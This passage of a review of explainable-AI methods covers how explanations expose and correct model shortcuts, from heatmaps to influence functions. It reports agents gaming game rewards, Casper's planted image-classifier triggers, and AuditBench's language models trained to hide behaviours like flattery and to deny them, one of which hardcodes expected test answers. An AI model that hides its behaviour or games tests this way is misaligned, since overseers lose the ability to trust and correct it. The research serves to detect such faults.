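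In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earned more points than climbing to the child, so the agents stayed there. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the child, and the agents then completed the level. Such corrections can introduce new faults. In a skiing game, a reward based on the distance to the flags produced an agent that stopped between them, and the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

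*Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes a simulated tennis player with a similar weakness. The agent won 98.2% of the time against balanced opponents, but a chart of its actions, which is a global explanation, shows that it played mostly defensive shots regardless of the opponent's skill. The developers expect this style to fail against people who adapt, and consider it a basic limitation of their simulation and reward.

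### When the unfamiliar method is better

A model's strategy can look wrong just because the reviewer would have chosen a different one. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps at 200 stages of an agent's training. The ball became relevant first, then the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 stages, the columns at the edges of the wall. The agent had started to dig a tunnel there so that the ball would bounce above the wall and score many points without the paddle. Good human players do this too, but a beginner reviewing the heatmaps might see relevance far from the ball and mark it as a mistake.

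The same agent had a real fault elsewhere. If it lost the ball while the paddle was far to one side, it kept trying to move further that way and never started a new ball, unless one of the random actions built into its play started one. Approving of its tunnel would not have justified trusting the rest of its play.

The pneumonia model also contained both a dangerous pattern and an improvement on human judgement. Medical experts in the original project had divided each continuous measurement into ranges, with ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of letting it learn its own curves, its AUC dropped by about 0.01. Doctors were right to object to the asthma graph, but redrawing every curve to match their own categories would have made the predictions slightly worse.

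Some of the curves have features that nobody can yet classify. The risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be an accident of the data. If treatment is the cause, the problem is the same as with asthma, and smoothing out the jump could improve decisions about care but make predictions of what will happen under current practice less accurate.

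When a model can be tested fairly, the results are better evidence of whether it has a fault than how familiar its method looks. The repaired Pong agent plays without tracking its opponent, which a human coach might object to, but it scores as well as it did before the repair. It wins with nearly vertical shots, which are hard for the opponent to catch.

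## Will an explanation reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

The copyright tag in the horse pictures is famous because Lapuschkin and colleagues found it. Someone who inspects heatmaps and misses a fault has nothing to report, so famous cases can't show how often explanations lead people to a fault they did not already suspect. To measure that, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether its explanations reveal it.

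### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the model's weights and the inputs it received after training. They compared 15 attribution methods for image classifiers, including LIME and versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their main measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look, from close to 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones.

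For the shortcut, they pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier could then tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps reflected this, with 13 of the 15 methods scoring between 0.44 and 0.70 when compared with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background.

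The other faults were harder to see. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared heatmaps of the same picture from a model trained on the wrong label and a model trained on the right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps would have given little help to a person searching for wrong labels. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output end. Several methods still produced nearly the same heatmap, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps. But the finding about the copyright tag doesn't rest on heatmaps alone, since Lapuschkin and colleagues also moved the tag. Finally, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. With the simplest method, the heatmaps resembled those from a clothing classifier (similarity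 0.70), even though the two ranked the pixels in completely different orders.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and a heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or random weights because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the heatmaps. For the model with the shortcut, most said that the heatmap did not highlight what they had expected, but the ratings varied widely, with medians of 2 or 3 depending on the method, and some people still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could judge dog breeds for themselves, which they could not do in an unfamiliar field.

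### Inspectors who don't know what to look for

The background experiment also favored the explanations, because every picture contained the shortcut and the researchers knew where to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a classifier for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

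They trained models to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to recognise dog breeds. In each faulty model, one class of training images carried an added cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible. They then compared heatmaps from faulty and sound models, again using SSIM. The scores below are for the hand X-rays and the simplest attribution method, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

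| Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on an image with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue | The method points to the cue | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Faulty and sound model, both on an image without the cue | Nothing alerts the inspector | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Faulty and sound model, both on an image with the cue | A sound model looks faulty | 0.51 | 0.48 |

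The attributions pointed to the tag when it was in the image, but barely reflected the blur. All four attribution methods in the study also raised false alarms, giving weight to the tag even in models that ignored it.

The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions for clean images don't reveal the shortcut. But by their rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the heatmaps of the faulty and sound models did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, argues that some methods may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. However, such a difference is of limited use to the engineer, who has no second model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

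Two other kinds of explanation had a similar limitation. In concept activation, the inspector collects images that share some property, and the method measures how strongly that property affects the model's prediction of a class. The method detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the attributions, but only if the inspector thought to test for them. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, looked the same in faulty and sound models. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's list contained more tagged images, but the inspector had to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the images had in common.

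The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
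| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations doubted the faulty model somewhat more than people who saw only predictions. But their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and nobody would withdraw a medical product over that. The median fell to 2 only for people who were warned and given concept activation, a method that requires somebody to name the suspected cue.

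More recent tests fit this pattern. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model for recognising emotions in speech, trained on recordings with added coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92 (guessing would give 0.5), and the paper concludes that the explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know of it. Like the hospital tag, a cough is easy to notice and confined to one place. The explanations also gave the cough some weight in a model trained on the original recordings. This may be accurate, because a model with few coughs in its training data could be sensitive to them.

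*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for false alarms. It adds an irrelevant detail to the test inputs of models trained on clean data, such as the word "peach" in 95% of one class's sentences, and checks whether the explanations start to highlight it. The paper's proposed correction lowered its error score for every explanation method and dataset tested, which suggests that better methods can prevent some false alarms.

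### The chance of seeing the fault at all

Even a clear and faithful explanation is useless if the inspector never opens it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers measure whether explanations help. Some researchers ask people to identify the fault and say whether they trust the model. Others ask people to choose between a faulty model and a sound one, measure how much the model improves after people give feedback, or count how many corrupted training examples the explanations uncover. Many of these studies show people only cases that contain the fault, which is help a real inspector doesn't get.

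Idahl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier of film reviews. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the data, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review. Its accuracy on ordinary test sentences with "movie" dropped to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. The highlighting on "movie" is easy to notice in a sentence such as "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", but fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word. An inspector who opens ten explanations at random has at most a 29% chance of seeing even one of these sentences, and about a 4% chance of seeing two.

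They recommend that test designers confirm that the model has adopted the planted shortcut, as the drop to 47.5% did here. The shortcut should also look natural. An earlier dataset marked positive sentences by inserting the word "text" at random, as in "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Readers can spot the stray word in the raw data, so finding it is weak evidence that explanations help.

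One remedy is to choose the cases better. The selection algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues used for the newsgroup classifier picks cases that cover the most influential words, and Idahl and colleagues consider clustering heatmaps another promising approach. Clustering worked well for the copyright tag, which was always in the same corner. A shortcut that moves around the picture or affects all of it would probably not cluster as neatly.

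Another remedy is to group the model's errors and look for what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested two algorithms that do this, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of pictures and described where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found other pictures that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

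The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with a random selection of errors, though only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. Even when a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group, it was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as the overall rate for the two algorithms. A likely reason is that the algorithms search for errors, so they may group ten stop signs in the snow that the model missed and leave out the many snowy stop signs that it found. Students also saw different things in the same pictures, and the three who looked at each group all agreed on only a quarter of the groups.

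Grouping errors can also miss a shortcut that usually gives the right answer on the available data, because such a shortcut leaves few errors to group.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of similar results in AI research. It collects evidence that several kinds of explanation, including attributions, can look plausible even when a network has random weights and has learned nothing.

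In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) found a related weakness in attributions for trained networks. They trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contained a certain patch, such as a smiley face. They then tested whether heatmaps from 16 attribution methods highlighted the patch. Most of the methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. A heatmap that mainly follows outlines will usually highlight the object in the picture, so it will look reassuring whatever the model relies on.

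*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical remedy, which is to apply the same explanation method to many randomised copies of the network and ask how often they do as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_real) / (B + 1)

where T is a score for the explanation, T_real is its value for the trained network, and B is the number of random networks. If 4 out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to make a value below 0.05 possible.

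The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Information in the words can survive a pass through random layers, where a probe can still detect it. The successful probes therefore did not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test.

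Trained networks pose a harder problem than random ones, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and comparing them with chance won't show which is right. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state what an explanation is supposed to predict, report how uncertain it is, and present all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses without testing them. Searching for an unsuspected fault is exploratory, so the inspector still has to test whatever the search finds.

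### Changing the suspected cue

The most direct test is to change the cue and watch the prediction, as researchers did with the copyright tag and the invisible Pong opponent. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a measure they call the spurious score:

score = Pr( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class that the model predicts for an image x without the cue, and j is the class that went with the cue in training. If a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the hospital tag makes it assign 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers classed a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

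The same score showed that some models relied on the blurred background, although the attributions had hardly indicated this. Changing a cue can therefore confirm a fault that a heatmap misses, but only if somebody has thought to test that cue. It can also show that a model does not have a suspected fault.

Adding a cue is often more informative than removing one. If a picture contains a tag, a rider and a hurdle, removing the tag may not change the prediction because the other cues are sufficient, even though the tag alone could have produced the same prediction. An edited input can also mislead, because the model may react to the edit itself, such as the sharp border of a pasted patch. Real examples avoid this problem. *UNMASK* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, starts with real texts that contain the cue but have a label that contradicts it, and only then generates altered texts.

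The test shows only that the model relies on the cue, not whether it should. Adebayo and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field. The pneumonia model's use of asthma requires the same kind of judgement.

### Getting to the right suspicion

If confirming a suspicion is fairly easy, the hard part is having the right one. Attributions can only describe inputs that the inspector already has, so Casper and colleagues also tested methods that create images from scratch to provoke a chosen answer from the model. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. One trigger was a fork, which made the classifier label pictures containing it as a cicada. Others were styles, such as a picture redrawn with the texture of wood grain. For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

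Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers, even though the correct answer was always on the list. A real inspector would have to think of the answer without a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

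Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test on language models, with an AI agent as the inspector. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing the regulation of AI, and trained every model not to admit its behaviour. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

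With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but the agent did slightly worse with them on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

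One of the internal tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into learned features that people can often label. In their 2026 paper on interpretation as evaluation, Lee and colleagues report that such tools can help find simple shortcuts but often return nothing useful on data unlike the training data. In *AuditBench*, these tools helped little overall but were useful in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed it features about AI governance.

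When another model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder brought up a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not find the fault. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such evidence better. But the agent also had an advantage that inspectors usually lack, because its instructions said that there was something to find.

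## How does feedback on an explanation change the model?

Once a person has confirmed a fault, someone has to turn feedback such as "this word should not matter" into changes to the model's parameters. EluciDebug's users could do this by dragging a word's bar, but the developer of a neural network usually has to retrain it or train it further in a way that takes the feedback into account.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. At each step, the training procedure calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. Feedback on an explanation can enter this process through the training examples or through the loss. Ribeiro and colleagues changed the examples by deleting the words their workers had marked. But this removes each word from every text, including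 texts where it matters. Deletion also doesn't work for the corner of a picture, because some pixels have to be there.

### Copies with the irrelevant part altered

Instead of deleting anything, Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, add examples. Their method, CAIPI, was the first to carry out explanatory interactive learning. It starts with a few labelled examples, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a model trained on the labelled ones. Each round has five steps:

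1. An algorithm picks a case from the pool, usually the one the model is least certain about.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME shows which parts of the input contributed most.
3. The person checks both. If the label is wrong, they give the right one. If the label is right but the explanation contains irrelevant parts, they mark those parts.
4. For each marked part, the program makes c copies of the case. It alters that part in each copy and keeps everything else, including the label.
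5. The program adds the case and its copies to the training data and trains the model again.

The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out. In symbols, the person's correction is the set

C = { j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the person considers part j irrelevant },

where wⱼ is the weight that LIME gives to part j. The person can therefore only mark what LIME displays. If they mark two words and c is 5, the program makes ten copies.

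The program can alter a part by giving it a random value, switching it to a different value, or copying the value from another training example of the same class. Copying would do little to remove a cue that the whole class shares, since the copied value would usually contain the same cue.

CAIPI may also miss cases that contain a shortcut, because it picks cases the model is uncertain about and a shortcut can make the model very confident. Teso and Kersting suggest that future versions could choose cases by their explanations, using the selection algorithm from the newsgroup experiment. When the model predicts the wrong label, CAIPI asks only for the right one, although the explanation is then wrong too.

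For a simple classifier, a short calculation shows why the copies help. Suppose the classifier adds up weighted features, and training requires every example to be on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. Two copies of the same case differ only in the irrelevant feature, which has the value v₁ in one copy and v₂ in the other. If both copies are exactly on the margin, their scores are equal, so

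w · (v₁ − v₂) = 0,

where w is the weight of the irrelevant feature. Since v₁ and v₂ differ, w must be zero. Copies further from the boundary don't impose this condition, so in practice the copies push the weight towards zero without guaranteeing that it gets there.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a grey patch to a random corner of each picture. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. They trained a neural network with different numbers of copies per training picture, giving the patch a random shade in each copy.

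| Copies per training picture | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

One copy of each picture produced most of the improvement. Training accuracy fell because the network could no longer use the patch to predict the answer. The experiment tested only the effect of the copies. Nobody had to find the patch in an explanation, because a program that was given each patch's location corrected every training picture.

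In another experiment, the researchers tested the full loop with a simulated user. Pictures of 5 × 5 coloured pixels could be classified by either of two rules: the four corners have the same colour, or the middle three pixels of the top row all have different colours. Every picture satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels couldn't show which rule was intended. The corrections steered one type of support vector machine towards the intended rule but had little effect on another type, which tends to spread its weight over many features and could go on using both rules.

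### A penalty on the wrong reasons

The developer can also leave the examples alone and make the model's use of the irrelevant part costly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a part of the input changed slightly. They train the model to minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) · log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ A(n,i) · ∂/∂x(n,i) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k) ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

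The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. For training example n and class k, y(n,k) is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability the model gives to class k. This term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

The middle term is the penalty on wrong reasons. x(n,i) is part i of example n, such as one pixel, and ∂/∂x(n,i) is the rate of change, or gradient, with respect to that part. A(n,i) is the person's feedback, which is 1 if they marked the part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Unmarked parts add nothing to the penalty, and for marked parts it grows with the square of the gradient. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters θⱼ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

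Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant parts because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and because the gradients should be small when the model is sure of its answer. They also preferred a penalty to removing the marked parts, since people's markings may be imprecise.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. Developers normally choose such numbers by accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data contain the same shortcut, so this method would lead them to use no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty on wrong reasons are about equally large. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but when the penalty was much too strong, the model did not learn from the labels and did no better than guessing.

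The researchers used gradients rather than LIME because the penalty needs a new explanation for every marked example at every training step. For pictures of handwritten digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation, while a gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

The digit pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection, with a grey patch added to one corner. In the training pictures, the patch's shade depended on the digit (180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7, for example), while in the test pictures it was random. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. With the patches marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. Teso and Kersting also applied the penalty to their clothing pictures, where accuracy reached 85.3%, about the same as with three to five copies per picture.

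People don't have to mark every example. On the coloured-pixel pictures, marking the corners in about 5% of the training data made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty marked pictures, or 0.2% of the data, were enough if every small training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure for people who can't say in advance which parts of the input are irrelevant. It trains a model, marks the parts with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a second model that has to rely on something else. After several repetitions, an expert can compare the models and choose the one with the best reasons for its predictions. On the digits with patches, the second model reached normal accuracy. Later models sometimes went back to using the patches, so the expert's choice matters.

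### One correction worked both ways

Suppose a film review classifier adds up a weight for each word. It has given a weight of 2 to the name of a fan website, which appears in all the positive reviews and none of the negative ones. A person says the name should not matter.

The penalty is easiest to calculate in the simpler form given by Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, which squares the gradient of the model's output. If the output is the sum of the weights, the gradient for the name is simply its weight, w. With a penalty strength λ of 1, the penalty is λw² = 4, and it changes at a rate of 2λw = 4 as the weight changes. A training step of size 0.1 moves the weight to

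2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6.

With the penalty alone, the next step would reduce the weight to 1.28, and each further step would reduce it by another fifth. But the prediction loss pushes the weight back up, because the name still perfectly separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. The weight settles where the two effects balance.

The formula used by Ross and colleagues behaves slightly differently. If a two-class classifier turns its score into a probability p in the usual way, the penalty for a marked review is w²(1 − 2p)². This is close to w² when p is near 0 or 1, and zero when p is 0.5.

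Now suppose the developer changes the data instead. Ten positive reviews contain the name and ten negative ones don't, so the chance that a review with the name is positive is 10/10 = 1. The developer copies each review, removes the name from the positive copies and adds it to the negative ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. The name now appears in ten positive and ten negative reviews, so the chance falls to 10/20 = 0.5. Reviews without the name are also half positive and half negative, so the name no longer helps predict the label.

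The result depends on how the developer makes the copies and which reviews people correct. If the program sets the name to present or absent at random, about half of the copies will be identical to the originals. One random copy per review lowers the chance that a review with the name is positive only to 15/20 = 0.75, and five copies lower it to 35/60, or about 0.58. LIME explains a text by the words it contains, so a person would cross out the name only in positive reviews. If the program copies only those reviews and removes the name, every review with the name is still positive, and the chance stays at 1. These copies do weaken the cue, because half of the reviews without the name are now positive, but the name will still help predict the label unless some negative reviews contain it.

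Adding the flipped copies stops the name from helping the model predict the label, whereas the penalty leaves the name useful but raises the loss when the model relies on it. This may partly explain why, in the experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), changing the data raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, while constraining attributions raised it by at most 1.6. But to change the data, the developer has to know how to alter the cue without damaging the rest of the example, which is easy for a name in a review but not for a shadow in an X-ray. For the penalty, the developer only has to mark the cue, but the model must be one whose gradients the developer can calculate. CAIPI works with any model that can train on new examples.

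### When single gradients are not enough

A gradient describes one pixel or word at a time, and some faults don't belong to any single part of the input. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise the contribution of a group of parts instead. They use contextual decomposition, which follows the group through the network layer by layer and splits the final score g(x) into two amounts:

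g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β(x) is the contribution of the group, including interactions within it, and γ(x) is everything else. The new loss is

L = prediction loss + λ Σₙ Σ_S | β(n,S) − target(n,S) |

where S is a group of parts in example n and the target is the contribution that the person thinks it should have. For an irrelevant patch, the target is zero.

This version also needs less memory and computation. Penalising a gradient requires calculating the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition produces its scores while the network makes its prediction, and a developer who retrains only the last layers can skip the calculations for the earlier ones.

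A reliance on colour is a fault with no fixed location in the image. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, so it had learned colours rather than shapes. Because a single pixel has a colour but no shape, the researchers penalised the contribution of individual pixels to make the network rely on combinations of them. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing, so this penalty corrected only part of the fault. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. On digits with a grey patch in the corner, both methods worked, scoring 97.2% and 99.0%.

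The researchers also used photographs of skin from a public collection for training cancer classifiers. About half of the harmless cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancers do. A program marked the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into regions and selecting those with a colour unlike the skin tone typical of the collection. On photographs without patches, the network's AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so the benefit over discarding them was small. With the gradient penalty, the AUC fell to 0.75, but the computer's memory had limited the settings the researchers could try.

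Feedback can also set a feature's target importance above zero. Using data on whether defendants reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained a model to give *more* importance to race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the model recommended for jail fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the model lowered the figure for Black defendants only to 44%. The researchers attribute this to other features, such as age, being distributed differently in the two groups, which the model can take into account only if it uses race. They also warn that wrong feedback will produce a wrong model, just as wrong labels do.

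Ghitu and colleagues address a different problem with gradients. In a complicated network, the gradient can be close to zero at a training example and very large right beside it. Training may then satisfy the penalty at the examples without making the network ignore the marked part. Their method alters the marked part slightly in many ways and penalises the largest gradient it can find:

λ · max ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

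Here f is the model's output, ∇f is its gradient, m marks the irrelevant parts, and ⊙ limits the calculation to those parts. The double bars measure the overall size of the result, and ε limits the size of the changes. Finding the exact maximum takes too long, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, by searching step by step for a bad one, or by calculating an upper limit. Across their tests, accuracy averaged 6 percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods, and marking 20% of the training examples was enough to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

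### Tracing a prediction back to its training examples

A person can also object to the examples from which the model learned. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if a particular example had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, but doing this for thousands of examples would take far too long. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

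I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

z is the training example and t is the test case. ∇L(z) lists how much the loss on z would change with each of the model's parameters, and ∇L(t) does the same for the test case. H, the Hessian, records how steeply the average training loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more influence to an example that pulls the parameters in a direction where the other examples offer little resistance. The raised T and the dots stand for multiplying the lists and adding up the results.

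I(z, t) is the rate at which the loss on test case t would change if training example z counted slightly more in training. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes that loss by about −I(z, t)/n. With 1,000 examples and an influence of 50, removing z would lower the loss by about 0.05, so z is harmful for this prediction. An example with a negative influence is helpful, because removing it would raise the loss.

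The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of a neural network. Koh and Liang compared its estimates with the results of retraining for a small network that had not finished learning, and found a correlation of 0.86. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for large models, so they approximated its effect.

The researchers tested whether measuring the influence of training examples could locate a fault in a model that predicts which diabetic patients will return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. The fault was hard to see in the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being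 a child. But when the researchers examined the prediction for a misjudged child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next training example. This result would tell a developer to look for more records of children.

Influence can also help people find wrong labels. The developer calculates each training example's influence on itself, or self-influence, I(z, z), which estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it hadn't been trained on it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that correctly labelled examples usually have similar examples that support the same answer, while the model has to adjust specifically to fit a wrong label. A large self-influence is therefore a reason to check the label.

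Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then simulated a person who checked the most influential emails first and corrected any wrong labels. This restored the classifier's accuracy with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or checking in random order. The simulated person never made a mistake. The feedback was an ordinary label, and the explanation was used only to choose which emails to check first.

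More recent results depend heavily on the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, with fewer than 1% false alarms. On chest X-rays, wrongly labelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped more with those of correctly labelled images. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies the method to reward models, which learn from people's judgements of a language model's answers and then guide its training. The aim is to find judgements that reflect a labeller's bias.

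*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines influence with attribution to highlight the regions of particular training pictures that affected a prediction. A list of influential pictures doesn't identify those regions. In the paper's experiments, the method revealed shortcuts based on patches that ordinary attributions had missed.

### Feedback on influential examples

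*HILDIF* turns people's reactions to influential examples into new training data. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) designed it for tasks in which highlighting single words explains little. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", but models often predict that it does because both sentences contain the same words.

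The researchers used the language model BERT, trained on a large collection of sentence pairs. They chose five new pairs that contained a misleading pattern. For each one, they used a fast approximation of influence functions to find the 10 or 20 training pairs that would most reduce the model's loss if given more weight in training. One expert then rated each training pair's similarity to the new pair from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("very similar"), based on the misleading pattern rather than the topic.

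The program made ten altered copies of each training pair for every point of its rating, so a pair rated 1 ("very different") produced 10 copies and a pair rated 5 produced 50. It altered the sentences by substituting synonyms or by translating them into another language and back, and kept the original label. The researchers then trained BERT further on the copies. HILDIF's copies keep the pattern and reinforce what the model learns about it from the relevant examples, whereas CAIPI's copies change a cue to weaken it.

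The table shows accuracy on HANS, a test for catching models that rely on these patterns, for the version with 20 training pairs per new pair. Each cell gives accuracy first for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, then for pairs in which it doesn't. In the last column, every training pair received a rating of 5 without anyone looking at it.

| How the second sentence relates to the first | Original BERT | HILDIF | No human ratings |
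|---|---|---|---|
| Made of the same words | 99.6% / 1.0% | 92.7% / 20.8% | 99.3% / 3.8% |
| An unbroken run of its words | 100% / 1.3% | 99.2% / 18.8% | 99.2% / 4.0% |
| A complete grammatical unit within it | 99.0% / 5.7% | 90.8% / 41.6% | 95.0% / 32.3% |

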